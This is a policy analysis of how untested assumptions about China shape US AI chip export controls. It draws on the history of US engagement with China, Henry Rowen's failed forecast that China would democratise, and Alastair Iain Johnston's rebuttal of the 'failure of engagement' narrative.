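# How Wrong Assumptions About Rival States Persist and Distort AI Policy

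## What a strategic assumption is and why AI policy rests on several

A strategic assumption is a belief about a rival's aims, abilities or likely reactions that policymakers take as given and that their policy depends on. Every foreign policy contains some, because governments have to act before they know everything about a rival. Most do no harm, but a few are so central to a policy that it fails, or even backfires, if they are false. US policy towards China on artificial intelligence (AI) depends on several of these central assumptions.

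The limits on chip sales are the clearest case. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI systems and the machines that make those chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the larger aim is to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power they need for the strongest military and civilian AI models.

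The policy has loosened and then tightened. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that the bureau would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China with case-by-case review. One condition is that a seller may ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers. Ten months later the bureau added a restriction. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The January rule covered chips of up to 21,000 units each, so the threshold equals about 570 chips of that size, far fewer than the tens of thousands in a large AI data centre.

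### Four beliefs behind the chip limits

These policies make sense only if their assumptions are at least roughly correct about what China wants, how far behind it is, whether the limits constrain it, and what a lead is worth.

US officials have described China's aims in quite different ways. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule and referred to "our foremost enemy" and chips in "ill-intentioned hands". In a 2024 export rule in the Federal Register, BIS made a narrower claim, taken from that year's US intelligence assessment, that China is pursuing AI for mass surveillance and intelligent weapons. A government could want both without wanting to race anyone to the most powerful AI possible.

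Moolenaar also spoke of protecting "America's lead in the AI race", which assumes that the United States is ahead. BIS (2026) called the United States the global leader in advanced computing when it announced the November rule, but it did not say how large the lead was.

The limits work only if Chinese firms cannot replace what they lose. Firms have three obvious ways to try: smuggling chips, renting them abroad (which the November rule is meant to stop) and making their own. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note of December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds project that, with strict enforcement of US controls, the United States will have 17 times the computing capacity available to Chinese firms in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows fast.

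Another assumption, about the value of being ahead, is as much a belief about the technology as about China. Goujon and Reynolds put recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, at the centre of the dispute. Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, and many of those who favour tight controls think this process could soon give the front-runner a decisive advantage, so even a few months' lead might matter a great deal. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has played it down as one more step in the normal course of AI development. Huang's camp worries that tighter controls would only push China towards self-reliance, when the United States could keep it dependent on American chips.

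A government can reverse a policy without anyone having tested the assumptions behind it. BIS may have tightened its rules in November because someone had re-examined these beliefs and found the January version inadequate. But Goujon and Reynolds place the November rule in the context of a lost election, a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching Chinese customers through Singapore, and the Treasury taking over the drafting from Commerce.

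### AI in the two countries in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Its developer trains it by running huge quantities of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the output is good. Training the model, running it for millions of users and doing the experiments that lead to the next one all take compute, which means processing capacity, mostly advanced chips in data centres. Governments try to control chips in large part because chips are physical, expensive and made in very few factories, while ideas and algorithms spread through papers and the people who know them.

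Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and nobody can recall it afterwards. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put export controls on certain model weights, but the government never enforced it. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the category for weights.

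The leading US developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep their best models closed. The main Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, have published the weights of many of their strongest models. The best open-weight models in the world are now Chinese. They trail the best closed American models by some months, though the size of the gap depends considerably on how it is measured.

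Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary. Some people mean a system that passes demanding tests in every field. Others mean one that could do most paid work, which is much further from a chatbot than the first. Anyone who claims that China is or isn't racing to AGI therefore has to explain which AGI they mean and whose aim it is, since a company's ambitions may not be the government's. The word "race" is also disputed. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discuss why the two countries have taken different approaches to AI.

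### How a belief becomes an assumption

US military planning doctrine, quoted by Marshall in *Joint Force Quarterly*, defines an assumption as something "assumed to be true in the absence of facts". Planners need assumptions to continue planning. The doctrine also tells subordinate commanders to treat headquarters' assumptions as true unless they have proof to the contrary, though they should challenge any that look unrealistic. A guess made at headquarters might therefore come to be accepted as fact by those below. Marshall objects that the definition leaves out decision-making, which is a fair criticism because an assumption matters to the extent that somebody bases a decision on it.

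Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book on a method that began in military planning, singles out assumptions that are both "load-bearing" (the plan's success rests heavily on them) and "vulnerable" (events could overturn them). The assumption that the sun will rise tomorrow is load-bearing for every plan but not vulnerable. A plan for a first date on Friday assumes that the other person is free, and that assumption is both. The chip policy's assumption of slow growth in Chinese chip production also looks like both, judging by the gap between 17 and 5.

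Dewar also describes how planners forget such beliefs. They state an assumption openly, the plan works, and over the years the assumption becomes part of habits and standard procedures until nobody remembers making it. Worse, it can become impossible to challenge because everyone in the organisation accepts it.

### Intentions, capabilities, secrets and mysteries

Beliefs about a rival's capabilities cover things like how many chips it has and how good its models are, while beliefs about its intentions cover what it means to do. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA manual for intelligence analysts, lists understanding both as a persistent difficulty, especially when the adversary conceals them. Capabilities generally leave more evidence, though. A data centre draws power, and outsiders can test a published model. Intentions can also change much faster than chip-making capacity.

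A separate distinction is between secrets and mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody knows and is hiding, while a mystery is a question that even the people best placed to answer cannot answer yet. In *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, Nye, a political scientist and former US intelligence official, said of one question about Russia that Boris Yeltsin himself did not know the answer. Gregory Treverton explains in Smithsonian Magazine that an analyst can frame a mystery but cannot solve it, because the outcome depends on many factors that have yet to interact.

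Capabilities and intentions can each be either secrets or mysteries. The number of advanced chips now in Chinese data centres is a secret, and what Chinese factories will produce in 2030 is a mystery. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, quoted in geopolitic.ro (2024), treats an enemy's intentions as knowable in principle but "what a leader truly believes" as a mystery. Both are in someone's head, but Butler presumably meant that when a state acts on an intention, it produces orders, budgets and meetings that a spy can find. If China's leaders have ordered a push for AGI, that is a secret, but whether they would accept limits on AI after some future accident is a mystery that no spy could resolve.

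Nye warned that agencies that prize stolen secrets may miss how much good analysis of mysteries comes from varied open sources. Lieberthal (2009), in *The U.S. Intelligence Community and Foreign Policy*, found the same bias after interviewing US analysts and officials, and thought it especially harmful on China, where the unclassified material was growing fast. Lieberthal also reports that Colin Powell, as Secretary of State, told his briefers that they would be responsible for what they said they knew and did not know, and that he would be responsible for acting on what they merely thought likely.

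### Evidence that discriminates

Intelligence analysts owe much of their vocabulary on this subject to Richards Heuer, whose *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) grew out of articles he wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is.

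Suppose a parent thinks a feverish child has flu, and the only other possibility is chickenpox. If nine in ten children with either illness run a temperature (the numbers here are invented), the fever doesn't change the odds between the two. Then the child develops a blistering rash. If 95 in 100 children with chickenpox get such a rash and 1 in 100 children with flu happen to have one, the rash multiplies the odds of chickenpox against flu by 95, so even odds become 95 to 1.

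The rash is disconfirming evidence for the parent's belief because it is more likely if the belief is false than if it is true. It is also diagnostic evidence because it is clearly more likely under some of the rival explanations than under others. Evidence can be disconfirming without being diagnostic. A normal temperature, for example, would count against flu, since healthy children have one, but it would count equally against chickenpox and so would not help to choose between them.

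Heuer thought that most people pick a favourite explanation, collect facts that fit it and stop, without noticing that the same facts fit the alternatives. He advised looking for evidence against each explanation and keeping the ones that survive. The chapter includes a made-up exercise on whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. Saddam Hussein's public statements get no weight, because he might say one thing and do the other, but longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would count. By the same logic, a Chinese leader's speech promising to lead the world in AI is poor evidence of whether officials want AGI first or mainly want AI in factories, because officials with either aim would applaud it.

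### Wrong, untested and untestable

A belief is wrong if it does not match the facts, whether or not anyone has checked. It is untested if somebody could check it but nobody has. It is untestable if no observation available now could count against it.

People often confuse untested assumptions with wrong ones, and Dewar gives an example of an untested assumption that was wrong and one that was right. In 1940, a group of US officers was listing events that might lead to war, and one suggested a Japanese air attack on a navy base in Hawaii. The others dismissed the idea out of hand. Their belief was untested and wrong. In 1987, Dewar and colleagues found that a proposed US military doctrine assumed the country would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. That assumption was also untested, but it turned out to be right. Spotting it still helped the planners, who rewrote the doctrine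 to address openly how to keep the lead.

Untestable beliefs are harder to handle. Some concern mysteries and will become testable with time, as forecasts of Chinese chip output do each year. Others are hard to test because of how their holders frame them. Heuer warns against rejecting a hypothesis merely because nothing supports it yet, since you should not expect to see signs of a competent deception, for example. That is sound advice, but it also lets someone convinced that Beijing is hiding a crash programme for AGI count every sign of one as proof and every absence of signs as good concealment. Heuer recommends searching systematically and dropping the idea if the search finds nothing, which works only if the believer agrees beforehand on what a proper search would be.

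Officials should drop beliefs that are wrong and check those that are untested. When a belief can't be tested yet, they should be wary of basing major, irreversible decisions on it.

### The quarrel over the China record

Arguments about AI and China often return to the US policy of engagement, which widened trade, diplomacy and exchange with China from the 1990s to the mid-2010s. Many people now say that the policy rested on a convergence assumption, the belief that trade, growth and contact would bring China's economy, politics and foreign conduct closer to Western models. Some say Western governments were too trusting and held on to that belief for decades after events had turned against it. Others say this caricatures the West as naive, because most of the people who made the policy expected less than their critics remember and had other reasons for it. Still others say officials did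 too little to check their beliefs, and would have been just as exposed to error if they had leaned towards suspicion.

Which explanation is right matters for AI policy. Someone who thinks the West was too trusting will be inclined to assume the worst of Beijing this time. But if the problem was that nobody checked the assumption, assuming the worst without checking would repeat the mistake.

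## The case that the West clung to a false belief about China

The Trump administration officially adopted this view in its National Security Strategy of December 2017. The administration wrote that US policy had rested for decades on the belief that helping China to rise and bringing it into the post-war international order would make China more liberal, and concluded that this premise "turned out to be false." The China analyst Peter Mattis, in *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018), calls this a historic break with an assumption that had lasted through seven presidencies.

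A few months later, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner published "The China Reckoning" in *Foreign Affairs*. Both had worked on Asia policy under Barack Obama, so they were partly criticizing their own record. They wrote that Washington should start by "acknowledging just how much our policy has fallen short of our aspirations". Both later returned to senior posts under Joe Biden.

Critics fault Western governments mainly for holding the same mistaken belief about China for about 25 years, while China used the time to become rich and strong. They see the initial mistake as less serious, since anyone can misjudge a country that large.

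### What Western leaders said they expected

The belief is easy to find in speeches, some of which Tanner Greer collected in *Give No Heed to the Walking Dead* (2019), a post on his blog, The Scholar's Stage. In March 2000, while arguing for China's entry into the World Trade Organization, Bill Clinton said that people with economic power would demand a greater say in how the country was run, and that "the genie of freedom will not go back into the bottle". In 2005, Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, asked China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system, and said that "closed politics cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society".

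British and Australian leaders shared this belief. A paper from about 2008 by the Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank, quotes George W. Bush, Tony Blair and John Howard, then or recently the leaders of the United States, Britain and Australia, all looking forward to Chinese democracy. The paper disagrees with them, on the grounds that China was three times as rich as in 1989 but seemed further from political reform.

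The journalist James Mann attacked the belief in *The China Fantasy* (2007). He had lived in China in the 1980s and was there for the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests. In the book, he asked what would follow if, "twenty-five or thirty years from now", China were wealthier, more powerful and fully part of the world economy, but still a one-party state that repressed organised dissent. He thought hardly anyone in Washington was planning for that.

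Mann explains in Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018) that the word "engagement" changed its meaning. George H. W. Bush first used it after Tiananmen to defend continued contact with Beijing, arguing that isolation would make China hostile. Congress seemed ready to blacklist China at the time, and Davis (2025), in a review of David Shambaugh's history of the policy, describes Bush as searching for a rationale. Under Clinton, "engagement" came to include a promise of political change, because he needed an argument to get China's trade benefits through Congress every year. Mann thinks the promise was never realistic. The Communist Party had already rejected reform from within in 1989, when it removed its reform-minded leader, Zhao Ziyang, and sent in the army.

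Others who make this case are more forgiving of the original decision to engage China. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg argues in *Getting China Wrong* (2022) that Washington underestimated the party's "resilience, resourcefulness, and ruthlessness" and failed to see how much of the international order it wanted to revise. But he also calls engagement "a gamble rather than a blunder" and does not fault Western leaders for trying it, as Paul Heer notes in The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed* (2022). Greer even thinks that engagement nearly succeeded, and that the party reacted so fiercely for this reason.

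If Friedberg and Greer are right, the mistake was still believing in 2012 that China would open up, rather than believing it in 1995. That seems easier to defend. By 1995 Taiwan and South Korea had democratised as they grew rich, and the Soviet bloc had just collapsed, so the belief was at least a respectable hypothesis. Mann replies that these precedents were never much of a reason. Why should China open up, he asks, "just because Taiwan and South Korea had?"

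### Four expectations and what happened to them

According to Campbell and Ratner, Washington expected four things. Trade and investment would open China's markets. Growth and contact with the outside world would loosen political control. US military strength in Asia would persuade Beijing not to compete for the region. Membership in international institutions would lead China to accept the order that the United States and its allies had built after 1945.

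Only some of these four expectations involved trusting China too much. Hawks held the one about military strength. They thought little of Beijing's intentions but assumed that permanent American superiority would keep it in check, and Campbell and Ratner say that they erred too. All four expectations reflect faith in America's power to decide what China would do. Campbell and Ratner trace that faith back through George Marshall's attempt to broker peace in the Chinese civil war and Harry Truman's hope of keeping Mao's troops out of Korea. The Chinese scholar Wang Jisi, replying in *Did America Get China Wrong?* (2018), admired this self-criticism and said that Americans had often made the same mistake with other countries.

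China opened its markets considerably and joined the WTO in 2001. Mattis accepts that US companies gained access, but says they still had to form joint ventures and hand over technology to get it. Robert Kapp, who led the US-China Business Council, had testified to Congress that WTO membership would give companies a remedy against this practice. Mattis gives the example of American Superconductor, which began working with the Chinese state-owned company Sinovel on wind turbines in 2005. By 2011, Sinovel had paid a former American Superconductor employee to steal the company's source code and had backed out of $800 million in contracts.

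Beijing's own plans are better evidence of the government's direction than a theft by one company, which proves little. Made in China 2025, an industrial programme that the government published in 2015, named ten advanced industries and set a target for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and materials by 2025. A government moving towards a Western-style market economy would be unlikely to set such a target. Optimists could answer that Germany also had an industrial strategy, which partly inspired China's, and that Chinese officials called the targets non-binding.

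**Politics.** The Tiananmen killings of June 1989, which came before the policy of engagement had that name, were weaker evidence that China would not democratize than they now seem. South Korea's army killed protesters in the city of Gwangju in 1980, and the country held a free presidential election seven years later, so a massacre did not rule out a move to democracy. Western leaders mostly treated Tiananmen as an interruption in China's political progress. When Clinton said that China was on the wrong side of history, he implied that it would eventually change.

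Document No. 9 was much harder to reconcile with the belief. This internal party directive, which leaked in 2013, a few months after Xi Jinping became party leader, names universities, civil society and the news media among the sources of danger to the regime. Party officials wrote it for other officials, so nobody could dismiss it as a performance for foreigners. A party that meant to loosen control gradually would be very unlikely to issue such an order, but one that meant to stay in control might well do so. The directive therefore helped distinguish between these two intentions, which Tiananmen had not done.

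People who expected economic reform to come first and political reform later could still take heart in November 2013, when the party promised markets a "decisive" role in allocating resources. Many people also attributed the hard line to Xi personally, which suggested that it might end when he left power. Friedberg regards this as a widespread error, because Xi was pursuing aims he had inherited. Greer points out that the party announced its intention to resist Western influence as early as 2008, under Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao, and turned it into policy between 2010 and 2014.

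In July 2015, Chinese security forces detained more than 250 people who did public-interest legal work. Freedom House (2016), a US organisation that rates political freedom in every country, called the crackdown unprecedented. It also recorded modest judicial reforms that year, such as putting courts under provincial instead of local officials. So someone who believed in slow legal progress could still find examples of it in the same report.

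In March 2018, China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, as Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2019* (2019) records. Officials said this merely brought the presidency into line with Xi's more powerful posts as head of the party and of its military commission, which had no formal limit. That was true, but in 2022 Xi also broke with the practice of previous decades by taking a third term as party leader. The vote did little to change minds in Washington, where the administration had declared the premise false three months earlier.

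**Military primacy.** In 2012, China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea that the Philippines also claims, and it then built artificial islands on other reefs. The United States had the stronger navy throughout, but Mattis concludes that Washington was not willing to risk its sailors and pilots over reefs, and that Beijing could see this. Even a milder response, a bill by two senators to sanction the Chinese firms building the islands, did not pass. At the White House in September 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the islands, which gave people who wanted to wait a reason to do so, but China later put missiles on them.

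**The international order.** Mattis describes a related assumption, that shared long-term interests would eventually produce cooperation. In 1997 Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, listed the areas where this should happen: weapons proliferation, trade, Korea and the environment. Twenty years later, officials were still listing the same areas. Mattis thinks Beijing helped over North Korea mainly when Washington put pressure on it. In late 2005 the United States imposed sanctions on a Macau bank that held about $25 million of North Korean money. Chinese banks had reason to fear being next, and another round of talks followed. When the pressure eased, Chinese companies went back to evading the sanctions. His climate example, a 2016 agreement in which China promised what it had already decided to do at home, is weaker, since governments of all kinds sign agreements like that.

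Mattis also writes that when China did not act as officials had hoped, they concluded that Beijing had yet to make up its mind, when it had already decided not to act. Greer similarly criticizes the many American speeches on the "choice" facing China, which went on long after China had chosen. This reasoning protects a belief especially well because it treats every failure as a reason to keep trying. The report later discusses why intelligent people reason this way, as well as the objection by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston and others that officials never expected as much as their critics say.

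### Rowen's forecast

Nearly all of these expectations came without a deadline, but Henry Rowen of Stanford University set one. In his 1996 article "The Short March", he predicted that Freedom House would rate China at least Partly Free by 2015. Rowen had been president of the RAND Corporation and had chaired the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint estimates for the US intelligence agencies.

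Freedom House rates countries every year as Free, Partly Free or Not Free, based on political rights, such as fair elections and a real opposition, and civil liberties, such as a free press and independent courts. According to Stanford's summary of his later article *When will the Chinese people be free?*, Rowen had noticed that, apart from countries that lived off oil, every country with an income of at least $8,000 a head (in 1995 dollars, adjusted for local prices) was at least Partly Free. China was growing fast enough to reach about that level by 2015, so he expected it to be at least Partly Free by then.

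Rowen also reached his answer by comparing China with Taiwan. In a shorter version that the Hoover Institution published, he noted that Taiwan had scored 25 out of 100 in 1973, when it was roughly as rich as China was in the mid-1990s, and 33 in 1984. He expected China to score near 33 in 2015 and to rise much higher soon after.

He therefore argued that the United States should make China's normal trade status permanent and put no special obstacles in the way of its joining the WTO. He described the arrangement as a set of bets, in which "Washington bets that a rich China will become democratic". He hedged on security, since he also wanted the United States to arm Taiwan and defend its de facto independence, but he did not hedge on trade. Congress had debated China's trade status every year, which at least required some review of the evidence. Those debates ended after Congress voted in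 2000 to make the status permanent.

The political scientist David Zweig attacked the forecast in 1999, pointing to corruption and to a party determined to stay in power. In his reply, in *Undemocratic Capitalism*, Rowen granted most of this but complained that country specialists avoid comparisons. Every other state that had reached the income he expected of China had some political pluralism, so he asked why China should be the exception. It was a good question, and it put the burden of proof on people who knew a lot about China and less about the other countries.

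### How the date moved

*The Growth of Freedoms in China* (Rowen 2001) moved the forecast date to 2020. Rowen had recalculated China's income and now expected it to reach $7,500 per person that year (in 1998 dollars, again adjusted for prices), assuming per-person growth of 4.5 per cent a year. The regularity still held in 1998, when all 31 countries above $7,500 were at least Partly Free and all but Colombia, Mexico and Singapore were Free. Rowen joked that the date seemed to be slipping by one year per year, but he attributed this to the correction rather than to any change in China.

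In *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?* (2007), Rowen returned to the date of 2015, predicting that China would become Partly Free by then and Free by 2025. Faster growth probably explains most of the change in date, because incomes in China had been rising by 8.5 per cent a year.

This time he also used a statistical model, which he describes in *中國經濟發展與自由* (Rowen 2007), the Chinese translation of a lecture he gave in Hong Kong in December 2006. The economist Robert Barro had studied more than a hundred countries over time and found that income and primary schooling, including how far girls' schooling lagged behind boys', predict how democratic a country becomes. But institutions respond slowly, so a country's score today depends partly on its score five or ten years ago. That influence fades, and after twenty years or more the social variables account for nearly all of the score. A dictatorship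 that grows quickly will therefore be less free than its income predicts for some time, and will then catch up, even though the predicted level is also rising.

Because of the lag, the forecast predicted that China would still be near the bottom of the scale, so a lack of progress in the early years was almost no evidence against it.

Rowen projected that income per head would grow by 7 per cent a year to 2015 and 6 per cent after that, and that the average adult's primary schooling would rise from 4.1 years in 2005 to 5.2 in 2025. From these projections, the model calculated scores for electoral rights, on a scale from 0 (Freedom House's worst rating) to 100 (its best).

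| Year | Rowen's forecast for electoral rights | Category he forecast | Freedom House's actual category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 23 | Not Free | Not Free |
| 2015 | 40 | Partly Free | Not Free |
| 2020 | 56 | Partly Free | Not Free |
| 2025 | 70 | Free | Not Free |

Rowen acknowledged evidence against his view. In 1996 he had expected China to extend its village elections to townships by the mid-2000s, but it had not. The authorities had cancelled the result of one attempt, in Sichuan in 1998. He also reported the recent tightening of media controls and the jailing of a lawyer who had sued on behalf of women forced to have late abortions. But he described the media controls as a phase in a cycle with an upward trend underneath, and he said much the same about the courts. He thought the party could put off giving people electoral rights for a few years but not for decades. He called it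 inconceivable that well-educated people with an average income of about $12,000 would still have few voting rights in twenty years.

The regularity was also getting harder to state. Russia's income had reached $11,900 a head, and Freedom House had just downgraded it to Not Free. Rowen classed Russia as an oil country, since oil and gas brought in more than 60 per cent of its export revenue. Thailand's income was above $8,000 a head, but it had just had a military coup that was bound to make it lose its rating, and Rowen's response was that coups are rare. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, and the oil exception was there from the start. Still, a rule that needs two excuses in one footnote, eight years before its main prediction falls due, is probably less firm than it looks.

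Minxin Pei, a political scientist, replied the same year in *How Will China Democratize?* that it was too early to name a date. Pei accepted that Rowen's dates might prove right, but thought it more useful to ask how China could become free than when, and warned against underestimating the party's determination and skill in holding on to power. Pei's view of China was closer to the truth. But if Rowen had followed Pei's advice and not named a date, there would have been nothing to check in 2015.

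### The result

Rowen had forecast 40 for 2015. That year, Freedom House gave China its worst possible rating for political rights, which is 0 on his scale, and a 6 for civil liberties, where 7 is the worst. It also published a score out of 100 that combined the two. China's overall score fell from 16 for 2015 to 15, 14 and then 11 over the next three years.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives China 9 out of 100 for 2025, the year by which Rowen had predicted it would be Free. Its political rights score is minus 2 out of 40. China earned one point for its efforts against corruption and lost three for its policies in Xinjiang, Tibet and Inner Mongolia, because Freedom House subtracts points where a government deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a region. Taiwan, which Rowen had used as his guide, scored 93 in the same edition, according to Taiwan News (2026).

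Rowen's forecast clearly failed, and slow growth was not the reason. In 2001 he had named slower growth as one of the main risks to the forecast. In 2007 he expected Chinese incomes to reach about $3,000 a head by 2015 at market exchange rates, but Freedom House's report on that year puts them at about $7,600, roughly double his figure even after inflation.

It is less clear exactly what failed. John Chin reran Rowen's model in *The Longest March* (2018) and found that it did not predict democracy in China before 2030–35 at the earliest. If Chin is right, Rowen's dates were too early even for someone who fully accepted the theory that growth leads to democracy, and the miss in 2015 is stronger evidence against his forecast than against the theory. Chin gave further reasons to expect democratization to take a very long time. His result still gives the theory a few more years, but China would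 have to rise from 9 out of 100 far faster than it ever has.

Pei (2021), in *China: Totalitarianism's Long Shadow*, offers a reason why the theory might not fit China. Taiwan and South Korea were authoritarian, but China is post-totalitarian, and a party that once controlled nearly everything has far more ways to resist the effects of growth. This explanation is plausible and similar to what Mann and Friedberg say about the party's determination. But Pei proposed it after the result was known, so it deserves less credit than a forecast until someone uses it to predict something. Engagement itself may also have made the party more repressive. According to a review on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), Shambaugh argues that China's leaders became more paranoid as the country opened up. If he is right, there is little reason to expect that growth and contact would have worked given more time.

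### A dated forecast can be scored

Rowen's prediction was wrong, but others could learn from it. He named a measure, a year and an outside organisation to do the scoring, and he published his reasoning, so Chin could rerun it and find a problem. Clinton's genie remark gave no date, and Zoellick's sentence was even less testable. It sounded like a bold claim about China in 2005, but it could never be proved wrong, because no number of years of closed politics can show that closed politics is "permanent".

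A date alone isn't enough to test a forecast. Rowen moved his from 2015 to 2020 and back, each time for a technical reason. Broad categories don't help much either. Rowen correctly forecast that China would be rated Not Free in 2010, but he also forecast a score of 23, and Freedom House had given China the lowest possible rating for political rights throughout. Anyone who compared the numbers in 2010 would have seen that the forecast was off, five years before the headline prediction failed and two years before Xi took over. Because Rowen's trade advice depended on the forecast, that would have been a good time to reconsider the advice.

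Some people saw trouble earlier by watching what the party did. But observers disagreed about what each event meant, and each of the events above left believers some room to keep their belief. A number agreed in advance leaves less room. Mann's question about a rich, powerful and undemocratic China is close to a forecast. It can be checked between 2032 and 2037, 25 to 30 years after his book, which is about the earliest that China could be democratic under Chin's version of the model.

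## The case that the failure story misstates what was believed

The critics' case depends on what officials believed, which they mostly infer from speeches. Johnston (2019), a Harvard political scientist who specialises in China, went back to the speeches in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* and concluded that the critics had misread them. Johnston disputes three claims contained in the charge that engagement failed. The first is that Washington wanted China to support a US-led liberal order, but China did not. The second is that Washington expected engagement to liberalise or even democratise China's politics, but it did not. The third, which critics seldom state openly, is that the United States would now be better off if it had never engaged.

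### Which order was China supposed to join?

Johnston doubts that there was ever a single liberal order for China to accept or reject. He argues that the rules on territory, arms control, trade, the environment and political rights have different origins, and that some conflict. China strongly supports sovereignty and territorial integrity, which are older than any liberal rules, and it invokes them against the rules on how governments treat their own citizens. Its record on trade is mixed. Johnston cites figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on China's barriers to trade in services between 2014 and 2018. The barriers fell in 8 of 22 sectors, rose in 10 and did not change in 4. Most of the increases were small, and the average fell slightly.

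In a speech in October 1997, Clinton said that progress in six areas would draw China into the world's institutions: security partnerships; open trade; arms control; coalitions against terrorism, crime and drugs; the environment; and human rights. Johnston scores the policy on these areas and finds that China supports the existing rules more than it did in 1997 in all of them except human rights, where it has stood still or, under Xi, gone backwards.

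Five out of six is a better record than the word "failure" suggests, but the standard is low. For example, China was not yet in the WTO in 1997, so it could hardly have become less open to trade. Johnston acknowledges that his judgements are relative. He also says that some critics weight the areas arbitrarily, but counting them equally is a choice too. His list omits the South China Sea, where he says China is an obvious outlier.

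Even the list is uncertain. *Matters of Record* (Thomas 2019), a study for the Chicago think tank MacroPolo, takes six different items from the same speech. These are the US interests that Clinton named, and they include stability in Asia but not human rights. If Thomas is right about which list mattered, the one clear failure Johnston found no longer counts.

Zoellick, who had asked China to become a "responsible stakeholder", later made a similar defence of the record in *Can America and China Be Stakeholders?* (2019). He writes that China was the world's leading proliferator of nuclear weapons and missiles in the late 1980s, but has since stopped nuclear tests and joined the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He also notes that it supported 182 of the 190 Security Council resolutions that imposed sanctions between 2000 and 2018. The change on proliferation is the better evidence,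 because China gave up something it had been doing. As a permanent member of the council, China can bargain over a resolution before voting and veto it if the bargaining fails, so it might have much the same voting record if it had only ever followed its own interests.

### A freer society or a democratic state

Johnston mainly argues that the liberalisation officials predicted was a change in Chinese society, brought about by trade. They expected people with new jobs, foreign customers and access to outside information to want more choice in how they lived and a more responsive government. Whether the party would then loosen its control was a separate question, which depended on the party's own interests and on pressure from abroad. Officials generally hoped for limited improvement in human rights at most, and in practice gave even that a low priority.

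Their speeches do contain many qualifications. Johnston collected most of the examples below, and Thomas adds the one from Clinton.

| Speaker | What they expected | How they qualified it |
|---|---|---|
| Madeleine Albright, Secretary of State, June 1997 | Integration would have "a liberalizing effect on political and human rights practices" | Progress would be "gradual, at best", and was "by no means inevitable" |
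| Sandy Berger, national security adviser, October 1997 | An open China would find it "increasingly difficult to suppress ideas" | "Commercial diplomacy is not an adequate human rights policy" |
| Bill Clinton, June 1998 | Engaging China was the best way to serve "democracy and human rights" there | Trade alone would not "inevitably lead to greater openness and freedom" |
| George W. Bush, as a candidate, November 1999 | "Trade freely with China, and time is on our side" | "There are no guarantees" |
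| Robert Zoellick, September 2005 | "Closed politics cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society" | He went on to tell the party which reforms it needed to make |

Thomas also read Clinton's four main speeches on China, his autobiography and the seven annual national security strategies he published from 1994 to 2000. The line about the genie of freedom comes from the last of the four speeches, given when Clinton needed votes in Congress, and Thomas thinks he may have made it more emotional for that reason. In the security strategies, the administration's goals for China included nuclear non-proliferation, market access and stability in the Taiwan Strait. It also wanted progress on human rights, but Thomas found no mention of democratising China.

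Johnston found the same priorities among the specialists who ran policy from day to day. Chas Freeman, a diplomat who worked on China from the Nixon to the Clinton administrations, recalled that US policy aimed "almost entirely" at China's behaviour abroad. But Freeman wrote this in 2019, when few people wanted to say they had believed otherwise. Documents from the time are better evidence. Davis (2025), in *What Happened to "Engagement" with China?*, reports that Shambaugh read once-classified records in George H. W. Bush's presidential library and concluded that after Tiananmen Bush "did not hesitate" to put national interests first. In public, Bush was saying that commercial contacts had led to the protesters' demand for freedom.

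Johnston thinks the prediction about society has turned out fairly accurate. He cites opinion studies in which educated young people in cities, people with experience of the outside world and people who work in joint ventures tend to be more liberal and less nationalist than other Chinese. As he describes them, the studies compare groups, whereas officials predicted change over time. People who already hold liberal views may also be more likely to study abroad or seek work at a foreign firm. The studies are consistent with the prediction, but they don't show that trade changed people's views.

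### "I just think it's inevitable"

The quotation that is hardest for Johnston to explain comes from Clinton's press conference on 28 January 1997 (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997). A reporter said that the State Department was reportedly about to find no active dissidents left in China, because all were in exile or in jail, and asked whether engagement had failed. Clinton admitted that he had hoped for more progress, but said that isolating China would not have worked better when no other country was prepared to do it. He said that the time horizon for judging China had "to be broadened a little bit". He then predicted that social and economic change would increase liberty in China and that nobody there could hold it back, just as the Berlin Wall had eventually fallen, and said, "I just think it's inevitable."

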